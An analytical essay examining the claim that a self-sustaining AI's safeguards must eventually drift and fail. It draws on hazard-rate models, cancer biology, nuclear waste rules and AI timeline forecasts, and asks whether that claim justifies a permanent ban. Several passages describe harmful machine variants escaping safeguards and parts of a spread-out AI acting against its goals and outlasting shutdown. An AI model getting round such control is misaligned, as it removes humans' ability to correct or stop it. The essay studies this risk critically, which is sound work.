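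Hardware is the most obvious part of the system that can't be reset, since nobody can restore a worn factory to an earlier state by copying a file. Ellen says that software could detect and model only a small fraction of the variation in physical configurations. A factory can still measure new components against a stored design and scrap those that differ, as chip makers do now, but the tests would miss differences that are too small or too unexpected. Resets also erase anything useful the software has learned, so they do more harm to a system that needs to adapt quickly.

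### What corrects the corrector?

Any safeguard can develop faults. Ellen argues that a second safeguard would have to correct the first, a third the second, and so on without end.

Ellen would accept a sound guarantee that the risk stays below a low ceiling, so the safeguards need neither be perfect nor form an endless series. They can also check one another in a circle, so that none of them is the last. If each layer misses one fault in ten, six layers together miss one in a million, provided that, as with stored copies, they fail independently. If all six share a blind spot, they are no better than one at catching the faults in it, and selection would favour the variants that fall into it. Designers would therefore gain more from safeguards that work in different ways, such as code inspection, air samples and resets, than from many copies of the best one.

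In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen develops his comparison between lasting control and a perpetual motion machine. A perpetual motion machine fails because it loses energy to its surroundings. A learning machine would keep running, he writes, but its contact with the world would erode its ability to run as intended. The comparison leaves out the power supply. Perpetual motion is impossible because the machine has to work without outside energy, whereas a refrigerator stays cold for as long as it has electricity and someone repairs it. A computer with power and repairs can likewise keep correcting its memory. Physics rules out correction that uses no energy or that outlasts the supply, but neither limit prevents correction from working for a million years. If something else prevents it, the reason must be the complexity of what the system has to correct, which the analogy does not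 address.

A commenter on Ellen's 2025 essay proposed ending the regress with a core that never changes. The core would contain the system's intelligence and goals, with enough redundancy to preserve every bit. It would direct other machines that could learn and adapt but could not sustain themselves without it. Only the core would need protection from drift, and engineers are best at error correction when the thing they are protecting never changes.

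Part of Ellen's answer is that a fully autonomous AI must, by his definition, keep learning, so a machine that stopped would not qualify. This excludes a frozen core from his argument without showing that it would be unsafe or could not work. His more substantial answer is that constraints strict enough to guarantee safe behaviour would leave the AI too rigid to cope with the real world, so it would never become self-sustaining. The commenter found this intuitively sensible but asked where the limit lies, since a trade-off between safety and flexibility matters only if it takes effect before the machine is flexible enough to cope. Ellen has given no figure. In a footnote to *Designing for perpetual control*, he leaves open whether a stable core would be enough to prevent hidden changes elsewhere from making the whole machine unsafe.

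A related suggestion is that a superintelligence could turn itself into a monolith. Landry replied by asking whether people were now supposed to imagine a complex learning machine without any parts. This is a fair reply to the monolith suggestion, but the core proposal keeps the parts and only prevents them from rewriting the core.

A better objection is that the core would depend on those parts for its knowledge of the world. If selection favoured sensors and subsystems whose reports led the core to maintain them, even an uncorrupted core could make bad decisions because its information was false. The core also could not learn to recognise new kinds of harm without changing. The fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues propose are a compromise, because each one learns what it needs for a single decision and the institution then discards it, but they would still depend on accurate briefings.

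### Evidence from cancer

Large animals have a similar problem and have solved it well. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, and a cancer begins when mutations allow one of them to keep dividing. If every cell carried the same risk across species, elephants would have far more cancer than people, and few whales would live long enough to breed. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that cancer does not increase with size in this way across species, which biologists call Peto's paradox. Recent surveys of veterinary records find somewhat more tumours in larger species, but far fewer than their cell numbers would suggest. Bowhead whales weigh about a thousand times as much as a person and can live for more than 200 years. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one.

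Evolution has produced whales whose bodies suppress rogue cells among quadrillions for two centuries. This is evidence against the idea that control must weaken as a system gains parts. Ellen expects the interactions in a machine to multiply faster than its capacity to manage them, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to a whale.

Ellen answers that evolution maintained those defences because they helped the body survive and reproduce. His example is the barrier that keeps viruses out of the testes and ovaries, which persisted because it protected the offspring of animals that had it. A safeguard that people add to a machine for their own benefit has no such advantage, so he expects selection to wear it down. In the equation, the removal rate c would then fall over time, so a variant that began with c above s could end up with c below s.

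The biology partly supports him. Cancer becomes much more common in old age, when most people have finished having children and selection does little to maintain their defences against it. Cells that escape those defences can also survive for a very long time. Thousands of years ago, a tumour in one dog became contagious, and its cells still spread among dogs today.

But whales evolved their defences through millions of years of competition between whole animals, in which those with poor defences left fewer young. A machine that dominated the Earth would have no such competitors. No rival could displace it by dropping the safeguards, so pressure against them would have to come from its own parts. However, it also could not inherit defences from ancestors that had survived the same test, so its defences would have to be designed correctly.

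The makers of a self-sustaining AI could try to design it so that selection preserves its safeguards for people, as it preserves defences against cancer. For example, the code that protects people could also detect faults that would damage the machine, so that any part that lost the code would soon break down. Selection would then help to preserve the code, at least until a variant arose that kept the fault detection but lost the protection for people.

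## What "eventually" means over a human planning horizon

Even if Landry and Ellen are right that a self-sustaining AI's safeguards must eventually fail, the failure could come after ten years or after ten million. To plan for it, people would need to know the hazard rate, which is the chance that the safeguards fail in a given year if they have not failed before then.

### From a yearly risk to a date

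If the hazard rate stays at a constant value h, the chance that the event happens within T years is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

The term exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through all T years safely. It shrinks towards zero as T grows, however small h is.

| Hazard rate | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 500 years | Even odds after | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million a year | 0.01% | 0.05% | 690,000 years | Certain |
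| One in a thousand a year | 9.5% | 39% | 690 years | Certain |
| One in a hundred a year | 63% | 99.3% | 69 years | Certain |

A proof that loss of control is certain would therefore not establish which row applies. In the top row, people could safely ignore the risk for many lifetimes, while in the bottom row, a child born at the start of the period would probably live to see the disaster.

If an event has a constant probability h of happening each year, the average wait for it is about 1/h years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this rule to calculate how long people would live if they never aged. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If their rate never rose, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years, though they would still be certain to die eventually.

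Nobody knows h for a self-sustaining AI, and averaging the guesses before putting them into the formula would be a mistake. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a million a year. The risk over 500 years is then about 50%, because the AI almost certainly fails if the rate is high and almost certainly survives if it is low. Using the average of the two rates, 0.5% a year, would give 92%. If the AI did last 500 years, the chance that it had the high rate would fall below 1%.

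### Risks that fall, and risks that rise

Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall too fast. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its current size each year, so that it halves about every 69 years. Over all time, the yearly risks add up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the total chance of failure is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

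If the yearly risk falls too slowly, it can decline forever and disaster still becomes certain. Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), gives the survival curve for a risk that rises or falls as a power of time. In the third row of the next table, for example, the risk halves each time the system's age quadruples, and the total chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 4,800 years.

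| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1%, shrinks 1% a year | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each time the system's age quadruples | 9.5% | 20% | Certain |
| Starts at one in a million, grows 3% a year | 0.06% | Over 99.99% | Certain |

Some models of human extinction assume that risk falls rapidly. According to a comment in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner depends on the assumptions that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast enough. An AI's operators might reduce risk in a similar way if they learned from each near miss. But new technology can also create new dangers, so the assumption that risk will fall rapidly needs its own justification.

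Step 5 of Petillo's chain, that no system can have enough control, rules out such a fall. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen explains why he expects the shortfall to grow. A controller has to detect, model, simulate, compare and correct the machine's effects, and he says the losses compound at each stage. If each of the five stages handled 90% of what reached it, the controller would correct only 59% of the effects.

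A constant 41% shortfall would not by itself make the yearly risk rise. But Ellen thinks interactions outgrow control, so more and more harmful effects "leak through" over time. If the yearly risk rose with them, it would follow a path like the last row's, where a century of near-perfect safety would be a poor guide to the next four centuries.

However, the hazard rate depends on how often a controller misses a lethal effect, not on how many effects it misses overall. A controller could miss more effects every year and still become less likely to miss a lethal one, if it concentrated on the conditions people need. Ellen replies that humans could survive few of the effects that self-sustaining AI could evolve to cause. He gives no figure for how often the controller would miss a lethal one, so even a proof of step 5 would not establish the hazard rate.

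### Why drift may not have a constant rate

A constant hazard suits events whose probability doesn't depend on what happened before. For example, an asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth this year because none hit it last year. Selection-driven drift does depend on its history, because a variant that spread last year starts this year with more copies.

The process has two stages. How long a dangerous variant takes to escape the safeguards is a matter of chance, and a constant hazard rate may describe it well. The variant then takes a fairly predictable time to spread, and the danger can grow during that time without anything visibly going wrong.

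At the lower of the two invented escape rates from the discussion of error correction, a dangerous variant establishes itself about once in 17,000 years. If it starts as one copy in a billion, has a 3% advantage and spreads by weekly copying, it needs about 13 years to reach half the population. The chance that a variant reaches that share within 500 years is about 3%. At the higher rate, one such variant establishes itself every 17 years, and the chance rises to over 99% within a century.

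With a five-year hardware cycle, the same climb takes about 3,500 years. No variant could complete it within 500 years at either escape rate, although at the higher rate dozens would be partway through. Anyone who fitted a constant hazard to those first 500 years would conclude that the system was extremely safe.

### Risks of a transition and risks of remaining in a state

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, which call for different treatment. *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular condition, and a step risk as one that comes from moving into a new condition. Asteroids are a state risk, since the chance of a collision by 2030 is greater than by 2029. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

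Writers on AI usually treat it as a transition risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but a patient who survives has a lower daily risk of death than before. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the ongoing risks of waiting without such AI to be low compared with the one-time risk of creating it.

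Substrate-needs convergence makes AI a state risk as well. A machine that was safe on its first day would still be dangerous for as long as it ran. Sandberg treats a transition as a single spike of hazard, which lowers the chance of survival once by a fixed proportion. If x is the chance that the launch itself ends in disaster, then

chance of surviving T years = (1 − x) exp(−hT)

With x at 10% and h at one in a thousand, the total risk is about 19% over a century and 45% over 500 years. The launch accounts for most of the danger for the first 105 years, before drift overtakes it. Someone planning for their own lifetime would therefore worry mainly about the launch, while an institution planning for 500 years would worry mainly about drift.

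Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people face a low, constant death rate after a successful launch, which produces the 1,400-year life expectancy. Drift would add to that rate. If it had a 0.2% chance of killing everyone each year, life expectancy would fall to about 370 years, still far longer than anyone lives now.

### The periods people actually plan for

Most public planning covers decades or less. The European Union sets its budget framework for seven years at a time. The US Congressional Budget Office publishes ten-year projections of federal spending and a 30-year outlook, and the trustees of Social Security look 75 years ahead. Britain's legal target for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions is 2050, China's goal is 2060 and India's is 2070. Climate scientists commonly run their projections to 2100.

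The next table applies the three constant hazard rates to some of these periods, as if a self-sustaining AI had started running in 2026.

| Planning period | One in a million a year | One in a thousand a year | One in a hundred a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year budget projection | 0.001% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Net zero by 2050 | 0.002% | 2.4% | 21% |
| Climate projections to 2100 | 0.007% | 7% | 52% |
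| 10,000-year waste standard | 1% | Over 99.99% | Certain for practical purposes |
| Million-year waste standard | 63% | Certain for practical purposes | Certain for practical purposes |

A one-in-a-thousand annual risk of disaster adds up to only about 1 percent over a ten-year budget, but disaster would be almost certain within the period covered by the shorter waste standard. Finance ministries can use short horizons because their successors will revise the plan. Later revisions would not help if nobody could stop the machine once its harm became visible.

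### Waste that regulators expect to leak

Nuclear waste is the clearest case of governments writing rules for periods as long as some in the drift debate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 10,000-year standard covers the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a salt-bed repository in New Mexico. The agency first chose the same period for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository for spent reactor fuel in Nevada. But the National Academy of Sciences had advised in 1995 that the highest radiation doses might come much later, and that the geology was stable enough to assess for about a million years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit because it departed from that advice, and in 2008 the agency extended the period to a million years.

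These rules allow some leakage. Regulators assume that water will eventually corrode the containers and carry out some of their contents, so they limit how much may reach people. For Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy had to estimate the dose to a hypothetical resident about 18 kilometres away who drinks two litres of local well water a day. The average estimate may not exceed 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years, or 1 millisievert a year from then up to one million years. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

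The Yucca Mountain rules also let planners ignore any event with a hazard rate below one in 100 million a year, which is a 1% chance over a million years. The department's estimate for a volcanic eruption through the repository was slightly above that limit, so it had to model an eruption. The agency requires only a "reasonable expectation" that a repository will meet the dose limits, because nobody can prove how a site will behave over such periods.

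The same approach would let regulators accept that some harmful variants will escape an AI's safeguards, as long as the damage stays within a limit. But it works for waste for two reasons that may not apply to AI. Radioactivity declines by itself, so a container has less to hold in as time passes. Escaped waste also becomes more dilute as it spreads, whereas an escaped variant can copy itself, and a limit on leakage would protect people only if what leaked could not multiply.

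Experts also disagree about whether to seal the waste away or keep watching it. Supporters of sealing argue that no society can promise to guard anything for 10,000 years. US rules for the New Mexico repository reflect this view by barring its designers from counting on guards or maintenance for more than 100 years after closure. Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility prefers "rolling stewardship", in which each generation monitors the waste, repackages it when the containers age and trains the next generation to do the same. He thinks burial puts leaks out of reach and encourages people to forget the waste.

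Both sides can cite past experience. In 2014 a drum in the New Mexico repository burst because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. But people were also there to respond when monitors detected the release, and the site reopened almost three years later. In Germany, groundwater is seeping into the Asse salt mine, where the operators left about 126,000 drums of waste, and a 2013 law requires the government to remove them. France has compromised by requiring any deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can change their minds before it is sealed.

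Once a nuclear waste repository is sealed, the surrounding rock contains the waste without anyone's help. A running AI has no such barrier. Keeping it safe would require inspections, resets and air samples for as long as it ran, and these all need power, repairs and something to carry them out.

### Ellen's 500-year ceiling

Ellen's test requires a guarantee that the risk of extinction over about 500 years stays below a low limit, but it does not require safety forever. He rules out answers that meet the wording of the test but not its intent, such as humans dying of something else first. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* uses a longer period, defining "long term" as over a thousand years in practice and forever in theory.

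Ellen doesn't say how low the ceiling should be, but any choice implies a constant hazard rate.

- A 10% ceiling over 500 years allows about one in 4,700 a year.
- A 1% ceiling allows about one in 50,000 a year.
- A 0.1% ceiling allows about one in 500,000 a year.

An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would meet all three, even though it would certainly fail eventually. So the claim that control can't last forever doesn't show that an AI fails Ellen's test. He needs the stronger claim that the risk is too high within 500 years, or that nobody could know it was low enough.

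He has a good case for the claim about knowledge. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if nothing has gone wrong in n years, one can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. If an AI had run safely for 500 years, that would show only that its risk was probably below 0.6% a year. Showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below one in 50,000 would take 150,000 years without a failure, or many separate worlds to test. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which may not be true of the risk from drift.

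Any guarantee would therefore have to come from tests of the parts and an argument about how they work together. Nuclear waste regulators face the same difficulty and rely on models of rock, water and corrosion, which they can check against natural examples. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits ran as natural nuclear reactors about two billion years ago, and many of the waste products have moved only a few metres since. There is no similar example for checking predictions about AI. Ellen's demand for a guarantee is also stricter than the "reasonable expectation" that US law accepts for waste, though he can answer that a leaking repository could not kill everyone.

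### When the clock would start

The 500 years would begin only once an AI could sustain itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a similar milestone in January 2026. AI systems would reach it when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thinks they might reach it within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten.

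Cotra adds that such systems would have to find substitutes when materials ran short, and would probably have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, the kind of damage Landry and Ellen expect to kill people. Once AI companies had built a system that could do the physical work, they would also have to hand the work over to it. Cotra expects them to do so within a couple of years, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

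The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee points to small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still have not. He thinks humanoid robots lack the touch and precision of human hands, and that a machine that needs a factory repair every week is not worth buying. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps a chip factory running. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

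Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI would make existing machines useful. AI systems could learn the unwritten knowledge through training, or by trial and error. If factories now make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and output doubles every year, it would reach 100 million a year in about 13 years. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* warns that rapid doubling is much easier from such a small base, and that most buyers now want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

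Ellen is closer to Lee, since he does not expect a fully autonomous AI within the next few years. His warning is therefore less urgent than it would be under Cotra's forecast, but his timeline does not affect how long drift would take once it began.

The start date matters most over short horizons. If we take Cotra's median as 2036 and Lee's as 2076, a constant hazard of 1% a year would produce a 59% risk by 2126 with Cotra's date and 39% with Lee's. At 0.1% a year, the risks would be 8.6% and 4.9%. The 40 years between the two medians are small compared with the spread in published estimates of drift, which range from a few human generations to billions of years.

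It may also be hard to tell when AI has become self-sustaining, and so when to start counting the years. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she wants researchers to track how that number shrinks. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can keep an industry going without people, however badly. She doubts that anyone would notice when AI research first reached that point, because nobody would hand the work to machines that could barely do it. For the whole industrial chain, she expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people could be replaced.

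## Whether certain eventual loss of control is a reason never to build

Landry and Ellen claim that no self-sustaining AI can stay safe in the long run, and conclude that nobody should ever build one. Getting from the claim to the conclusion takes five premises.

1. Loss of control over a self-sustaining AI is certain, given enough time.
2. Loss of control means human extinction.
3. Past some point, nobody can undo it.
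4. No benefit that people receive before then outweighs the extinction.
5. Waiting will never make it safe to build.

### Why a distant disaster could require a decision now

Leaving a danger 500 years away to our descendants makes sense only if they will be able to act. At present people can stop an AI system because they run the power stations and make the spare parts. Once an AI ran its own mines, factories and power supply, people could stop it only by destroying it or persuading it. By then they might also depend on it. If machines ran the farms, hospitals and waterworks, switching them off could kill millions, and few people would still know how to do the work. The last chance to prevent the disaster could therefore come at the start of the 500 years, which is the best argument for a ban.

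Australia's cane toads show how early a slow process can become irreversible. In 1935 scientists released toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads now number in the hundreds of millions, and nobody has found a way to remove them. The invasion has sped up, from about 10 kilometres a year in the first decades to more than 50. Long-legged toads reach new territory first and breed with one another there, so the toads at the front evolve to spread faster.

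Unlike the toads, which nobody ever controlled, a self-sustaining AI might at first agree to shut down. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* imagines a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. If he cares about them, he will kill himself first. The commenter argues that an AI that cared about people would likewise switch itself off if it discovered that it was bound to drift.

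Petillo replies that this depends on when the AI finds out. An AI still inside a laboratory might only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea. If it had already spread across the world and some of its parts had begun to act against its goals, a shutdown could make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would keep running. The AI could easily find out that late, since a spreading variant stays rare for most of the time it takes to become common.

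Self-maintenance alone does not make a machine unstoppable. An army could destroy a self-sustaining colony on a single island. The point of no return depends on how large the system is, how well it can defend itself and how much people rely on it. The case for banning a worldwide system is therefore stronger than the case for banning a small experiment, although a small experiment can also spread, as the toads did.

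### Human societies also face certain failure

The first premise does not seem decisive, because it also applies to a world without AI. War, pandemics and asteroids all carry some risk of human extinction, and if their combined yearly risk never falls towards zero, extinction is eventually certain there too. Bostrom describes the choice as one between risky paths, and he expects the path without superintelligence to become riskier as other technologies grow more powerful.

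The decision therefore depends on which path has the higher yearly risk. Suppose humanity's risk of extinction without self-sustaining AI is 0.1% a year, so it survives for 1,000 years on average. If an AI removed that risk but had a 0.01% yearly chance of killing everyone, the average would rise to 10,000 years. Anyone who wanted humanity to last as long as possible would build it, even knowing that it would eventually kill everyone. If the two rates were swapped, they would not build it. Both rates are invented. An AI that left the other dangers in place would only add to the total risk.

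Human values drift too. Ellen largely agreed with the commenter who expected cultures devoted to reproduction to take over human society within a few thousand generations, roughly 150 times Ellen's limit for machines. So on his view, selection would eventually overcome the values of both humans and machines, and the two cases differ in speed and in what happens afterwards.

What happens afterwards differs because, as Petillo said of human industry, people who poison their air and water harm themselves, while machines would not. That difference matters for slow environmental damage, but it is less reassuring about sudden disasters, since a shared need for air and water did not stop governments from building thousands of nuclear weapons.

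Drift in human values may also be an improvement. Many Romans would have seen the abolition of slavery as an attack on their way of life, but hardly anyone today wants slavery back. A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* was unsure how to tell a drift in values from the same principles adapting to new knowledge. Nobody could defend extinction as an improvement or an adaptation, so the comparison with human societies weakens the first premise much more than the second.

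### India's cows

The same commenter suspected that Ellen's argument proves too much, because it seems to imply that no value except survival can last. Another critic offered Hindus as a counterexample. Most have refused to eat cows for many centuries, even though doing so would give them more meat. If a human culture can keep up such a restraint, the critic asked, why couldn't a civilisation of machines keep one that protects people?

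Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is very short for human evolution. That is about 160 generations, and a variant with a 3% advantage takes 460 generations to spread from one in a million to half of the population. But people can change their diet or religion within a lifetime, so selection among cultures has had far more opportunity than the number of generations suggests.

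Another weakness of the example is that protecting cows may benefit the people who do it. A living cow provides milk, dung for fuel and calves that can later pull ploughs. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a family without land can still own a cow and graze it on other people's land, so the custom also works as a form of welfare. To the extent that the custom is beneficial, selection would have supported it, and its survival is little evidence about whether restraints that bring no benefit would survive.

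Recent changes in India suggest that laws protecting animals can fail to maintain their numbers once people no longer benefit from keeping them. Tractors have largely replaced bullocks, and between the 2012 and 2019 livestock censuses the number of male cattle fell by about 30% while the number of females rose by 18%. Most Indian states still restrict slaughter, but farmers found ways to keep fewer of the animals that were no longer worth feeding.

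Ellen's best reply is that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal. Some Indians eat beef, and the norm survives because eating beef doesn't let a person grow or multiply without limit. A group of machines that took resources from the living world could use them to build more machines like itself. The other machines would have to stop it, much as Indian states prosecute illegal slaughter, and they would succeed only if they removed offenders faster than the offenders multiplied. The protection of cows in India shows that a restraint can last for many centuries when people enforce it and partly benefit from it. A restraint that protected humans from machines would probably also need enforcement and some benefit to the machines.

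### Whether everyone would die

One objection is that loss of control might leave some people alive, if the machines stopped expanding once the last pockets of life were worth little to them. Petillo calls this "grasping at straws", because selection acts on every part of the system all the time. He thinks sceptics must explain why any part of the living world would stay off limits indefinitely.

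More than two billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most of the organisms then alive. Descendants of those organisms still live in mud, deep rock and the human gut, where oxygen doesn't reach them. Growing populations leave places unoccupied when occupying them would take more resources than it would yield, even if no organism intends to spare the others.

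Humans are harder to spare than microbes because they need breathable air, fresh water, crops and moderate temperatures. A nature reserve cannot keep its own climate if the rest of the planet is heating up. A few thousand people might survive in sealed shelters, but only as long as they could maintain the shelters. Extinction is therefore a plausible result of unlimited machine growth, though the second premise requires that growth to continue until no refuge is left. If growth stopped earlier, the result could still be a catastrophe, but people might recover from it.

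Some people hope to avoid the conflict by merging with machines. Petillo answers that merging would move the conflict inside each individual, whose artificial and biological parts would still need different conditions. Ellen expects selection to remove the biological parts because they would hold the artificial ones back.

### What people might gain first

Even a machine that is certain to kill everyone could do a great deal of good first, and refusing to build it would mean giving up that good. About 170,000 people die every day, and in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom writes that he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

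In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch raises this to 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, building raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's model doesn't include drift, but a fixed extinction date is easy to add. If everyone still alive dies D years after the launch, the 1,400 years become 1,400 × (1 − exp(−D/1,400)).

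| Certain extinction after | Average years of life left, if the launch succeeds | Highest launch risk at which building lengthens lives |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,400 | 97% |
| 500 years | 420 | 90% |
| 100 years | 97 | 59% |
| 50 years | 49 | 19% |

By this measure, people now alive would gain from an AI that was certain to kill everyone in 500 years, or even in 50 if the launch was safe enough. The fourth premise therefore fails if only their life expectancy matters and superintelligence produces the medicine Bostrom hopes for.

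Both conditions are open to challenge. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic thought the paper would mainly serve people willing to let 97% of humanity die so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom replied in the discussion that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view limited to existing people.

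Bostrom also reaches more cautious conclusions in his more detailed models. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and accounting for this makes the best launch date later. He adds that better medicine could come from less advanced AI, or from specialised uses that don't require full deployment. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at today's rate.

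It would be better still to take the benefits and stop before the disaster. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The planner can switch the AI off once people are rich enough that further growth isn't worth the risk. If the AI were self-sustaining, the planner might not be able to switch it off, so the third premise provides much of the support for the fourth.

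### How much the distant future counts

The calculation above leaves out everyone born after the launch. To include them, we have to decide how much a death in 500 years should count today. Economists usually apply a discount rate r, which gives an event T years away a weight of 1/(1 + r)^T. The next table shows how many deaths today would count as much as the deaths of eight billion people in 500 years.

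| Yearly discount rate | Equivalent deaths today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion |
| 0.1% | 4.9 billion |
| 1% | 55 million |
| 3% | 3,000 |

At 3%, an AI that prevented every death in the world would make up for humanity's later extinction in its first 26 minutes. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the usual justification for discounting doesn't require it. In a formula that goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey,

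r = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of income per person, η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and δ is the pure preference for sooner over later. Growth is a good reason to discount money, since an extra pound matters less to someone rich. It is not a reason to discount lives, because being rich doesn't make death less bad.

The remaining term is δ. In 1928 Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later "ethically indefensible". Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. At that rate, an extinction 500 years away counts about 61% as much as one today, so the delay does little to justify accepting it.

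Discounting can also favour building later. When Bostrom applies a 3% rate to people's own future years, the best launch date moves later if AI would only lengthen their lives, because the extra centuries count for less while the risk of dying at launch counts for nearly as much as before. If AI would also make life much better, discounting favours an earlier launch.

Counting future people as much as present ones greatly strengthens the case for caution. In a 2003 article on delaying technology, Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. But what justifies the delay is the value of what people would do with advanced technology afterwards, so this is an argument for waiting. Giving up the technology forever would lose much of that value.

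### "Not yet" and "never"

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible choices call for extra caution. They considered whether to develop land that nobody could restore. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because that comparison omits the value of keeping both choices open while people learn more. Arrow and Fisher called this "quasi-option value".

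Suppose, for illustration, that a safe self-sustaining AI brings 100 units of benefit, an unsafe one does 300 units of harm, and a given design has an 80% chance of being safe. Suppose also that waiting ten years reduces the benefit of a safe AI to 90 units.

| Choice | Value if people learn nothing | Value if they learn whether the design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 12 | 72 |
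| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Building now looks worthwhile on average, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. But waiting is worth more than three times as much if people can find out within ten years whether the design is safe, because they will then build only a safe one. Waiting also beats a permanent ban, which is worth nothing. Even if the chance of safety is only 50%, waiting is worth 45.

Irreversibility is thus a reason to wait, but it is a reason never to build only if the fifth premise holds, that waiting can't produce a safe design or reliable evidence of one. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die during it will never benefit. The example subtracts ten units to account for this.

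Unreliable evidence of safety could also justify a permanent ban. Suppose the chance of safety is 50% and the test passes a fraction f of unsafe designs. Waiting is worth 45 − 150f, so a permanent ban is better once f exceeds 30%. If extinction counts as a loss of 300,000 units instead of 300, the limit falls to about one unsafe design in 3,300. A supporter of the ban could reasonably doubt that any test will ever be that good, particularly for a failure that might take centuries to appear. But they would still be relying on a version of the fifth premise, that the evidence will never improve enough.

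Models of when to launch AI lead to a similar conclusion. Bostrom cites a rule that people should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk they face while waiting. If that chance is 90% and the yearly risk is 0.2%, another year must add more than 0.18 percentage points to be worth the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

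If safety never improves, there is no point in waiting, so the choice is between building now and never building. Pessimism about safety research is therefore not enough to justify a ban. In Bostrom's model, slow progress favours an earlier launch unless the starting risk is extremely high. He recommends never launching only when the risk is that high and progress is negligible. The fifth premise supports a ban only if the fourth also holds.

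In the discussion of Petillo's post, one defender of the theory argues directly for the fifth premise. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, even though Boeing and its regulator had tightened their checks after two earlier crashes. The defender says that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that although learning reduces unknowns in ordinary engineering, an AI that keeps learning will keep creating new ones.

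Aviation doesn't fit that argument well. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 even though engineers never foresaw every fault. But they learned partly from crashes, which nobody could do after an extinction. Whether a system that rewrites itself can become safer in the same way depends mostly on whether Petillo's fifth step is true, and nobody has published a proof of that step.

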